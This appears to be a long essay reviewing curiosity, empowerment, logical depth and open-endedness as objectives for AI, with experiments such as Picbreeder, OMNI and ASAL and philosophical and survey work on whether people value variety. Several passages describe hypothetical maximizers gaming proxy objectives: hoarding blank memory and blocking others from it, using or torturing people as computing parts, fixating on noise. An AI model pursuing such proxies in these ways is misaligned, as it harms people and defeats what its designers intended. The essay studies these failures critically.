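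The repair blocks Yudkowsky's device but has two drawbacks. First, the error can't fall below some minimum, so the total reward is finite. An agent that had learned everything on the test would have no reason to discover anything else, whereas Schmidhuber wanted curiosity that never ends. Second, somebody has to choose the test. Mittal and Gupta warn that their guarantee doesn't show that the test covers everything its users care about. If the test contains only physics, the agent has no reason to learn about music unless that improves its physics.

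### Surprise as a reward

Schmidhuber's earliest curious agents, in 1990, were rewarded for prediction error itself, on the assumption that a model with large errors would improve. Noise breaks this assumption. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a study of rewards for improvement in prediction, places an agent on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Half of the cells show 200 new random black or white pixels on every visit. Even a perfect predictor can only guess halfway between black and white for each of these pixels, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. In the other half, the error can fall to zero. An agent rewarded for prediction error will therefore learn the predictable half and then spend the rest of its time in the noisy half.

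Surprise can still be a useful training signal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with no other reward learned to play many Atari games, and two of them learned to keep up long rallies in Pong. The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the maze's goal consistently. One proposed remedy was to have agents predict only what their own actions could affect. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails if the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the noise.

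To keep learners away from ordinary noise, Schmidhuber switched in 1991 from rewarding prediction errors to rewarding improvements in prediction. Mittal and Gupta found some evidence that this works. Their learner could practise on 24 kinds of learnable puzzle and 8 kinds of noise. It spent 50% of its practice on noise when rewarded for prediction error, and 22% when rewarded for progress on the sealed test. But a learner choosing at random would have spent 25% on noise, and rewarding progress led to only slightly better final accuracy than random choice (38.7% against 37.6%).

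### Keeping options open

Another proposal rewards an agent for what it could do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who stated the idea as a maxim: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." The paper also cites experiments in which people associated having little control with frustration.

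Researchers call the formal version empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information the agent could pass from one to the other:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions

Here A is the action, S is the later reading and I is the information that each gives about the other. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment more simply. If an agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states, its empowerment is log₂ N bits. Someone in a locked, dark cell where nothing they do has a noticeable effect has zero bits of empowerment, and someone who can choose among four roads has two.

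Empowerment is an attractive objective because it seems to favour freedom, health and tools, but an agent can also get a very high score from a screen. If it can set each of a million pixels to black or white and then see the result, it can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images and has a million bits of empowerment, far more than a landscape with a few thousand places to visit would give it. The score depends only on what the agent *could* display, so the screen can stay blank. A maximizer of empowerment might fill a galaxy with blank, writable memory, and would have a reason to stop anyone else from touching it.

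Restricting what counts as influence does not solve the problem. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a designer still has to decide what matters by choosing a sensor that selects which parts of the future state count. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) excludes writing directly to one's own observations, because such observations are poor evidence about the world. This rule still allows the screen, which is a physical object that the agent changes and then looks at. An AI could instead increase people's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a version for a human working beside a robot, which depends on how the robot behaves. This version takes a person into account, but it would still score a room with a million light switches above a room with a piano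 and a door to the garden.

### Depth as a goal

In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal treat Bennett's logical depth, the amount of computation behind an object, as a measure of intrinsic value. They derive three imperatives: preserve organized complexity, increase it, and promote its further growth. These may be reasonable advice for people who also have other values. But a maximizer of depth could fill the universe with computers working through an endless list of logic puzzles and recording a 1 or a 0 for each answer. The record would be extremely deep, but it would look like random digits.

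The LessWrong post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* tried to avoid this by including humanity in the formula. Let h be a complete description of humanity so far and u a description of the future universe. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for someone who already has h. The post proposed maximizing D(u/h)/D(u), in the hope that an all-powerful machine would then build on human history.

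Commenters soon found ways to score well without making anyone's life better. The machine might use people as the moving parts of a giant computer, or torture them if pain made them think harder. One commenter suspected that good futures would score high on the formula but not highest. Another replied that the same is true of counting smiling faces in the street, a standard example of a disastrous goal. This objection applies to every objective in this family, because a measure may rise with what people value in the situations they have experienced and still reach its maximum in a future they would not value.

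The proposal's author conceded that the formula was wrong. A second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced it with

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

This quantity is large if the future takes a long time to compute from scratch but little time to compute from the human record. The author argued that it would favour futures that continue human life over a planet covered in self-copying machines. One reader concluded that a machine pursuing this objective would instead run the human record through a hash function over and over and fill the universe with the output. The author wasn't convinced, and nobody in the thread settled the question.

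A simpler outcome, an otherwise empty universe with one sealed copy of the human record, already scores about as high as possible. Under Bennett's slow growth law, a theorem mentioned in the first post, quick processes can't turn shallow objects into deep ones. If u takes D(u/h) steps to compute from the human record h, its depth can be little more than D(h) + D(u/h). The score g(u) can therefore be little more than D(h), the depth of the record. The sealed copy gets roughly this score because D(u) is then about D(h) and D(u/h) is close to zero, so the machine would have a reason to protect the copy but no reason to keep anybody alive.

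### Two definitions of open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues, who call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable, didn't propose this as a goal for a maximizer. It can still be put to the same test. Let L(t, T) be the error that an observer expects to make in predicting a system's product number T after seeing the first t products. Hughes and colleagues write the two conditions as follows:

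- Novelty: for every t and every T after it, some T′ after T has L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Yudkowsky's device fails the second condition, because old keys don't help anyone predict a message encrypted with a new one. But a machine that tosses a coin every day and prints the full list of results so far meets both conditions. After 10 days, the observer knows 10 of the 100 results that the machine will print on day 100, so 90 bits are unpredictable. The day-101 list has 91 unpredictable bits, so later lists are harder to predict. After 20 days, only 80 bits of the day-100 list remain unknown, so watching for longer makes the same list easier to predict. An observer with enough memory who scores predictions in bits would have to call this machine open-ended forever.

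Hughes and colleagues address such cases by letting the observer decide what is interesting through the choice of error measure. Someone who doesn't care about coin tosses can use a measure that ignores them. The only restriction is that the observer must fix the measure without knowing the system. The definition therefore depends on the observer for a standard of what is interesting, just as novelty search depends on whoever chooses the behavior descriptor. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition and likewise refers only to "an observer".

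The observer's abilities matter as much as their interests. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. At first, each article helps with later ones. Once the reader's memory is full, they forget what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule, so the sequence stops being learnable. An AI with a larger memory could find it open-ended for much longer. Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, kept surprising observers for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

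Zhu and Van Roy do without an observer. They write the information that an agent needs to earn an average reward of ρ as

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing actions that earn at least ρ on average

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the action. B is the amount that has to keep growing in an open-ended environment.

An infinite supply of actions is not enough to make an environment open-ended. Suppose there are infinitely many levers with unrelated rewards. After a billion pulls, an agent has tried at most a billion levers, and identifying the best one takes only about 30 bits. A thousand times as many pulls would add only 10 bits. Unlimited rewards don't change this, because a lever with an enormous reward can still be identified in a few bits. Unlimited rewards aren't necessary either, since Zhu and Van Roy's example with the endless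 supply of features remains open-ended when every reward is 0 or 1.

In that example, about 16% of the features are good, and an agent that knows which ones they are needs roughly 0.6 bits per feature to record its choice. The amount of useful knowledge therefore grows with the number of features the agent has mastered. But a standard algorithm that considers all features at once switches on far too many bad ones, and one limited to the first 100 features can never use more than 100 bits. The successful algorithm starts with a few features and gradually considers more. So far, the theory covers only bandit problems, in which actions don't change the environment.

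This definition excludes the coin machine unless knowing the results helps someone earn a reward. But it doesn't distinguish rewards that are worth earning from those that aren't. The agent in the example spends eternity finding out which switches in an endless row have positive numbers behind them, and this would meet the definition equally well if the switches did nothing else.

Hughes and colleagues say that humans should be the most important observers, for both usefulness and safety. They warn that an open-ended system working on all of mathematics or all proteins could otherwise end up producing obscure theorems and useless molecules. A system could also keep producing things that are novel and learnable to it after people can no longer understand them.

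## Where human judgement enters the search

The most direct way to make people the observers of an open-ended system is to let them do the selecting. Researchers tried this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. Later systems replaced the visitors with neural networks trained on human-made pictures and text.

### Breeding pictures by taste

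Picbreeder opened in August 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that each picture came from a small network of mathematical functions, which calculated each pixel's shade from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors clicked on the pictures they liked from a screen of 15, and the program filled the next screen with altered descendants of those pictures. Some alterations added a function or a connection to the network, so the pictures could become more intricate. Visitors published pictures they were happy with, and anyone else could continue breeding from them.

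Letting people start from pictures already on the site made a large difference, because one person working alone usually gives up after 10 or 20 generations. On Picbreeder, 88% of the published pictures began this way. The average picture took 151 generations, of which its own breeder added only about 20. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published pictures, including faces, fish, landscapes and planets, and they looked nothing like what random networks of similar size draw. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley later counted almost 10,000 pictures after seven years.

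The site as a whole had no objective. Each visitor selected whatever they liked, and people with different tastes didn't have to compromise because each could start a separate branch.

Picbreeder also provides a rare direct test of whether people prefer complexity. A picture's network is a recipe for drawing it, so the network's size puts a rough upper limit on the picture's Kolmogorov complexity. Visitors could rate the pictures, and the correlation between a picture's rating and the number of functions in its network was only 0.12, so complexity in this sense accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. The correlation between a picture's rating and the number of generations behind it was 0.09. But every published picture had already pleased at least one person, so the link might be stronger if the ratings included all the pictures that visitors passed over.

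The pictures also reflected the taste of rather few people. The ten users who published most, about 2% of those registered, produced over half of the top-rated pictures, and most visitors to the site bred nothing. Secretan and colleagues admit that the results are not as good as the work of good artists.

### Aiming for the skull

One of the site's best-known pictures is a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether a program could breed it on purpose. They took six Picbreeder pictures and made each one the target of an automatic search, using the site's own software. The program, rather than a person, selected the pictures that most closely matched the target, pixel by pixel. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures each.

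| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached the target | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The lineage that led to the skull on Picbreeder involved about 1,100 pictures (74 screens of 15), while a single failed run of the automatic search went through 4.5 million.

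Woolley and Stanley trace the failure to the skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these images because they liked them. A program that selects for resemblance to the skull discards them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would discard them even faster. Even the successful runs improved the likeness one patch at a time and ended up with clumsy networks. The rediscovered crescents needed 26 connections on average, while the original had seven.

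This is good evidence that resemblance to a goal can be a terrible guide to reaching it. It is weaker evidence that people are especially good at finding skulls, since nobody on Picbreeder had set out to find one. Visitors went through at least 140,000 screens, or about two million pictures, and the skull was among the best things they found. Finding one particular picture is far harder than finding any of the many pictures that somebody might like. Woolley and Stanley similarly remark that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They suggest judging such systems by whether they keep producing interesting things in general.

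On that standard, the visitors' contribution was to judge each picture on its own merits as it appeared. Novelty search makes no such judgement, so it can accumulate images of static if it compares pictures by their pixels.

### A classifier in place of the visitors

People get tired and can judge only so many pictures, so the next step was to automate the judging. *Innovation Engines* (2015) used an image classifier, a neural network that had learned to name objects in photographs from examples people had labelled. The search worked like MAP-Elites, keeping the picture that scored highest in each of the classifier's categories. A picture counted as different if it looked like a different kind of thing. In principle, this solves novelty search's problem with static. The researchers entered some of the pictures in a juried art show.

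But a search that selects for a classifier's confidence can also find pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that a classifier assigned to familiar categories with high confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. Such networks were nearly as good as people at naming the objects in ordinary photographs, but the search produced images unlike those photographs, and for these the classifier's confidence was a poor guide to what a person would see.

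Goodhart's law applies to learned models used as judges as well as to short formulas. Even an enthusiastic art jury wouldn't change this, because a jury can admire a picture without agreeing with the classifier's label for it.

### Marking the dull tasks

Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune gave human judgement a more modest job. In their system, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), a language model helps an agent decide what to practise next. The agent lived in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of the game Minecraft, where it could gather materials and make tools. The researchers picked 15 tasks as interesting and diluted them with two kinds of distraction:

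- 90 dull tasks repeated an interesting one with a number attached, such as collecting seven pieces of wood.
- 1,023 near-impossible tasks stood for everything far beyond the agent's abilities. The agent always failed at these.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing tasks. The first picked them at random. The second favoured tasks with high learning progress, meaning the agent's success rate on them was changing. This is a practical measure related to Schmidhuber's compression progress. The third, OMNI, also used learning progress, but first gave the language model GPT-3 a list of what the agent could already do and used it to predict which other tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplied the chance of practising each task predicted to be dull by 0.001.

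If all 105 possible tasks offered equal progress, an agent that followed learning progress alone would spend 86% of its practice on the dull ones. With OMNI's adjustment, the figure falls to 0.6%. The agents trained for 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. These are the medians of ten runs:

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and dull tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
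|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3 | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The agent that had GPT-3's help also learned more tasks overall, even though it hardly practised the dull ones. An agent that can make a stone pickaxe presumably has little trouble collecting seven pieces of wood.

Zhang and colleagues argue that every attempt to write down a formula for novelty, diversity or interestingness has led to pathologies, because the search ends up satisfying the formula but missing its purpose. For example, an agent that seeks learnable tasks could spend forever arranging silverware in slightly new ways. The criticism carries some weight because it covers the researchers' own work, including novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley invented, and MAP-Elites, which Clune helped invent. They now think that people recognise what is interesting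 without being able to define it, and that a language model has learned enough from human writing to do roughly the same.

The Crafter experiment supports only part of this. It shows that learning progress needs a filter against trivial variations. But the researchers had created the dull tasks with a simple rule, and an equally simple rule ("ignore tasks that differ only in a number") would have excluded them. A version of the system that was given the correct labels did about as well as the one that used GPT-3. GPT-3 also handled dull tasks that were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them, which is more impressive because each kind would have required a new rule.

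A harder test used a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. GPT-4 proposed tasks, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks this way than with randomly generated tasks. However, each method's count included only tasks sampled by that method, so the counts are not fully comparable.

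The language model in Crafter was also harder to exploit than the image classifier, because it sorted a fixed list of tasks and the agent got no reward for changing the result. A system that rewarded the agent for inventing tasks the model called interesting would be much more likely to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Searching for interesting worlds

Other researchers have used learned judges to choose the rules of a simulated world. The program ASAL, by Kumar and colleagues, runs a simulation, takes pictures of it and passes them to CLIP, a neural network that learned from pictures and captions on the internet. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. Let z(T) be the list for the picture at time T. With the sign arranged so that higher is better, the open-endedness of a world is

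score = 1 − the average over T of [the highest similarity between z(T) and any earlier z(T′)]

This is much like the score in novelty search, except that it compares each moment with the same world's past. A pattern that blinks between two shapes scores close to zero, because almost every picture exactly repeats an earlier one. A world that dissolves into static should also score low if CLIP represents different pictures of static similarly.

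Kumar and colleagues applied the formula to every close relative of Conway's Game of Life. The rules of each world specify, for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight, whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives. These 18 yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, sets of rules, few enough to test them all. The highest-scoring worlds kept changing without freezing or exploding, and Conway's own rules scored in the top 5%.

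It's reassuring that Conway's rules, a famous favourite, did well, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 sets of rules. Nobody has shown that people would find most of the others as interesting.

The researchers also checked whether the learned judge was necessary, using a different search that looked for varied sets of worlds in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking birds. They ran it with CLIP, with DINOv2 (a network trained on pictures without captions), and with a plain comparison of pixels. Judging by eye, they found CLIP's collections slightly more varied than DINOv2's, and both clearly better than those based on pixels. This agrees with what one would expect from novelty search, but nobody else judged the results. DINOv2's performance also suggests that human verdicts may matter less here than training on many pictures of the world.

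Kumar and colleagues limited their search for open-endedness to relatives of the Game of Life, leaving out the other kinds of world they studied. Early trials hinted that it is hard to get lasting novelty from Lenia and Boids. In neural cellular automata, a neural network supplies the rules, so almost anything can happen, and the researchers suspected that a search might find no meaningful structure. At the extreme, a simulation that could set every pixel of a video directly would be useless for studying how complexity arises. The limits of the Game of Life's relatives therefore supplemented CLIP's judgement by keeping the search away from worlds that CLIP might wrongly rate as open-ended.

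*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, by Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), also uses a model to choose each target after the first. A person supplies the first target, a phrase such as "a caterpillar", and ASAL looks for a Lenia world that resembles it. The model Gemma-3 then receives a video of the result, with instructions to be bold and creative, and proposes the next target. The researchers ran eight rounds from each of nine starting phrases.

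In one version, each new world had to match only the latest target. Its open-endedness score rose by 0.009 on average between the first and last rounds, with an uncertainty of 0.004. In the other version, a world had to pass through all the targets so far, in order. Its sequences were easier to follow, but the score rose by only 0.002, which is indistinguishable from no change. Some patterns vanished, and Gemma-3 sometimes repeated the same proposal. In a run that started from "a flower", it proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

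Even the larger gain is small on a score that averaged 0.052, and eight rounds are too few to tell whether the novelty would last. A judge model trained on a great deal of human culture can apparently still get stuck, at least when it is this small.

### What mathematicians single out

Unlike these experiments, *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) directly measures how well a formula matches human interest, in this case in mathematics. It uses Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics with 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand. Most are minor steps, but mathematicians have singled some out by listing them as a file's main results, putting them on curated lists such as "100 theorems", or naming them. These three groups hardly overlap.

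Gangloff computed 15 features for each theorem, using only information available once the theorem has been proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, the number of areas of mathematics the proof draws on, and the theorem's similarity to earlier ones. Gangloff then used a statistical model to weight the features. To test a ranking, Gangloff measured how often it placed a singled-out theorem above another from the same area, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

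| Ranking by | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Full profile | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Full profile and language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

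No single feature ranked theorems as well as the full profile. The language model did better than in the table when it was also given the proofs. It then roughly tied with the profile on main results and named theorems and beat it on curated lists, apparently because it had learned which results mathematicians teach and celebrate.

Much of this taste is common to all three groups. On main results, the profile scored 75.8% with one set of weights shared across the groups and 78.3% with weights fitted to that group alone. Chance is 50%, so the shared weights keep 25.8 of the 28.3 points above chance, or 91%. They keep 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Giving each area of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Individual authors have stable tastes of their own, but these are small compared with what they share.

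The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on deep chains of results from several areas. This resembles Bennett's logical depth, since a short statement that takes a lot of work to prove scores well. The features that measure a theorem's later use, including how much it shortens later proofs (a form of compression), added nothing to the profile.

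Mathlib is the work of one community, so Gangloff also tested the weights on two other libraries. The weights predicted one library's "100 theorems" almost as well as weights fitted there, and did well on theorems named after people. But they failed on elementary laws such as the commutative law. In one library, they ranked these laws below ordinary results. The commutative law depends on almost nothing and has a short proof, yet mathematicians could hardly do without it.

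### Is interest complicated, or have the formulas been too short?

Zhang and colleagues would take all this as support for their view that a machine can learn what is interesting only from a large amount of human data. Rewarding pixel differences favours static, rewarding learning progress favours counting wood, and even the best single feature of a theorem misses much of what makes it interesting. On this reading, interestingness is complex in much the way that LessWrong writers say human values are.

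Gangloff's numbers can also be read more optimistically. One feature, the longest chain of earlier results, takes one line to define and captures 80% of the profile's above-chance signal for main results and about 64% for the other two groups. Fifteen weights do as well as a large language model in most of the comparisons. Perhaps earlier researchers gave up on formulas too soon and should have tried adding several together.

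The optimistic reading is largely right about predicting what people have singled out, but it may not hold when such a list is used to steer a powerful search. People wrote the theorems in Mathlib and had reasons for including each one, so the worst rubbish never got in. By contrast, an agent rewarded for the length of the chain beneath a theorem could cut one proof into a thousand trivial steps and call each a theorem. An agent rewarded for long proofs of short statements could carry out pointless calculations. Gangloff gives this last example, and adds that Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

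One of Gangloff's experiments comes close to testing this. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to special cases. The task was to use the profile to pick the original from each group, the kind of choice that an agent generating its own theorems would face constantly. Without clues from the text around the original, the profile picked correctly in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. That small advantage mostly disappeared when the test used a type of variant that the weights had not been fitted to.

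Language models that learned from human writing compute some of the features on the list, and most of the others depend on how people divided mathematics into areas and separate results. The weights also come from human choices. Although there are only 15 of them, they aren't a simple objective, because they have no meaning without the library and the language models.

A short formula could still work, since researchers have tried perhaps a few dozen, mostly one at a time. Complex judges can also fail. Nguyen and colleagues fooled a classifier that contained far more human data than any of these formulas. In one version of the test with variants, the language model found the original in only 45% of groups, compared with the 26% expected from guessing. The evidence favours the complex reading for anything that has to withstand a hard search, but complexity alone doesn't seem to be enough.

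Birds and brains evolved without anyone choosing the interesting organisms, which is an objection to the idea that a search needs a judge. As Woolley and Stanley put it, "Nature has no final objective". But organisms had to reproduce, and this minimal criterion kept out most worthless variety. Picbreeder and its successors have no such criterion, so people or their substitutes do the excluding. Evolution also didn't select for what people like. Most species are probably microbes, and people breeding organisms the way they breed images in Picbreeder would surely have produced more of the ones they find appealing, such as butterflies.

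## Whether variety is what people value

Visitors to Picbreeder produced variety by keeping whatever they liked, so their choices don't show whether they wanted variety for its own sake. Several philosophers have argued that variety in itself makes an outcome better, though each attaches conditions.

### The case for variety in itself

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that God chose the most perfect possible world, the one with the simplest hypotheses (roughly, laws) and the richest phenomena. He saw that following some law or other is not enough. If someone scatters ink dots on paper at random, a mathematician can always find a formula for a curve through all of them, but the formula will usually be so complicated that the dots might as well follow no rule. In the *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz added that multiplying one thing, however noble, would be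 a kind of poverty, like filling a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

Leibniz described the best world as one that produces rich phenomena from simple laws. Conway's Game of Life does this too, so a world can fit the description with nobody in it. But in the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, Leibniz also makes the happiness of minds one of God's chief aims.

The philosopher Franz Brentano had a narrower principle, which Roderick Chisholm developed in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986). They held that, other things being equal, it is better to combine two different goods than two similar ones. Suppose that looking at a painting, looking at it again and hearing a piece of music are each worth 10. Under this principle, seeing the painting and hearing the music is better than looking at the painting twice, although each pair adds up to 20.

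The example may work only because a second look is usually less enjoyable, in which case the second look wasn't worth 10. A fairer test would use a viewer who has forgotten the first look and enjoys the second just as much. Some people will still prefer the music, and others will find that they cared only about the enjoyment. Even if the principle passes this test, it doesn't establish how large the advantage of variety is. It also applies only to things that are already good, so it gives no reason to want variety in things that aren't, such as patterns of static.

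Robert Nozick went further in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), arguing that value consists largely of unity in diversity. The more varied the material and the more tightly it is unified, the more valuable the result. A blank page has no variety and static has no unity, while a play has a good deal of both. Like logical depth, this account ranks the three as most readers would. But a tapeworm that passes through several hosts, with a different body and way of feeding at each stage, also unifies very diverse material, and few people would want a galaxy full of tapeworms.

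### Four ways a varied future can fail

A future could be full of varied and impressive things but have nobody to experience them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society more intricate and technically advanced than any on Earth today in which no one is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. His earlier essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), describes how competition could lead there. If people existed as software and could hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs, those who handed over more would get more work done at the same cost and displace the rest. Eventually the economy might consist of programs that do their jobs very well and feel nothing. Competition was the best reason to expect lasting inventiveness, but on this account it could also remove everyone who might enjoy the inventions.

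Nobody knows whether a future of efficient minds would lack consciousness, since such minds may need it or have it as a by-product. Not everyone agrees, either, that a world without experience has to be worthless. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. But this only ranked one world without experience above another, and by *Ethics* (1912) Moore had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling.

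Life on Earth does include feeling, and much of it is probably unpleasant. Charles Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 that he couldn't believe a benevolent and all-powerful God had deliberately created ichneumon wasps, whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Another species of such wasp raises a count of species as much as another species of butterfly does. Reproduction also leads to many early deaths. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a year, but in a stable population, an average of only two offspring per pair survive to replace their parents.

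Someone who admires the diversity evolution has produced could still hesitate to start the process again on a million other planets, because suffering may exceed enjoyment among animals. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that it probably does. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the mathematics behind this conclusion, and they now think the balance could go either way. The balance also depends on whether a newly hatched fish can feel anything.

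Varied and happy experiences might also be illusory. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described a machine that gives people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank. He expected most people to refuse because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they had. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to suppose they were already in such a machine and could leave. Roughly half chose to stay, even when he described the life outside as that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. People may refuse the machine partly out of attachment to the life they already have. But the other students chose to leave a life they knew, which is hard to explain if they placed no value on reality.

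The last kind of failure is variety in respects that people don't care about. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* imagines meeting aliens with a different sense of what counts as the same. If a pixel in a new shade were enough to keep them interested, humans would find their civilization extremely repetitive. If they were much more easily bored than humans, they might study one day of one human life and ignore the rest of humanity. Humans would find such aliens chaotic, because they would always drop a game before they got good at it. Only species with a similar sense of boredom would find each other's art both new and good.

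*Complexity based moral values*, a LessWrong post, tries to explain which differences matter without listing them. It suggests that many ordinary moral judgements rest on a rough sense of complexity. On this view, happiness seems worth having when it comes from rich experiences in an intricate brain, but banal when it comes from a wire and a battery. One commenter objected that people want each other to be happy for *specific* reasons, which happen not to be simple. People are glad when someone enjoys a painting, but wouldn't be if that person's happiness depended on whether the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars they saw on the way to work was prime.

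The post's author replied, correctly, that this arithmetic is far simpler than appreciating a painting. But another rule could be as complicated as anyone liked, and the commenter asked whether the author would take a pill that made happiness depend on an elaborate and irrelevant calculation. A different commenter compared complexity to consistency, since making beliefs consistent doesn't make them correct even though correct beliefs are always consistent. Similarly, the things people value may all be complex, but making something more complex need not make it more valuable. This account seems better, and it also explains why formulas for complexity keep rewarding the wrong things.

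### How much people want a varied life

Psychologists have asked people how much variety they want for themselves. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate propose that a good life can be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. A psychologically rich life contains a variety of interesting experiences that change how a person sees things, and some of them may be painful.

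Oishi and other colleagues had earlier asked people in nine countries to choose just one of the three kinds of life. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life* lists the countries as the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Angola. The table combines these results, as reported in Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*, with a later Swedish survey from *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*. For that survey, Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen (2022) asked 707 people to rate the importance of each kind of life from 1 to 10.

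| Kind of life | Share choosing it, lowest to highest country | Average importance in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% to 69.9% | 7.68 |
| Meaningful | 14.2% to 38.5% | 7.36 |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% to 16.8% | 6.46 |

The share of people who favored a rich life was smallest in Singapore and largest in Germany. Quartz's *What does a good life look like* puts it at 16% in each of Japan, Korea and India, and reports that this preference was no more common in Western or wealthier countries than elsewhere.

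The Swedish ratings have the same order as the forced choices but show a much smaller gap. People who would give up a rich life for a happy one can still want some richness. Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen also found practically no correlation between the importance people gave to happiness and to richness, so those who want one don't especially want or avoid the other. Respondents rated security and opportunity, which the survey grouped under welfare, highest at 8.24. They were recruited through Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical of Sweden.

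People show a stronger wish for variety when asked about their regrets. Oishi and colleagues asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most and how their lives would have changed if they could undo it. About 28% of the Americans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. One regretted missing four years of college and the interesting experiences it might have brought. Among the Koreans, 35% chose richer, 27.6% happier and 37.4% more meaningful. But people often regret chances they didn't take, so this question may bias answers towards richness as much as the forced choice biases them towards happiness.

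*Individual differences in lay conceptions* (2026) also found that people consider happy and meaningful lives more typical of a good life than psychologically rich ones. In a second set of Swedish respondents, psychological richness narrowly failed to improve predictions of how good people judged their own lives to be, beyond what their happiness, welfare and sense of meaning already predicted. It improved predictions slightly in a third set, who compared themselves with the average person.

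In *Psychological Richness*, the psychologist Kashdan doubts that the rich life is a single thing. Kashdan reports a draft reanalysis of the original questionnaire in which the answers formed four or five separate groups, with questions about novelty in one and questions about boredom in another. When Oishi's team let participants describe an ideal life in their own words, the participants mentioned family, work, money, stability and peace, and richness mostly came up after the researchers had put it on a list.

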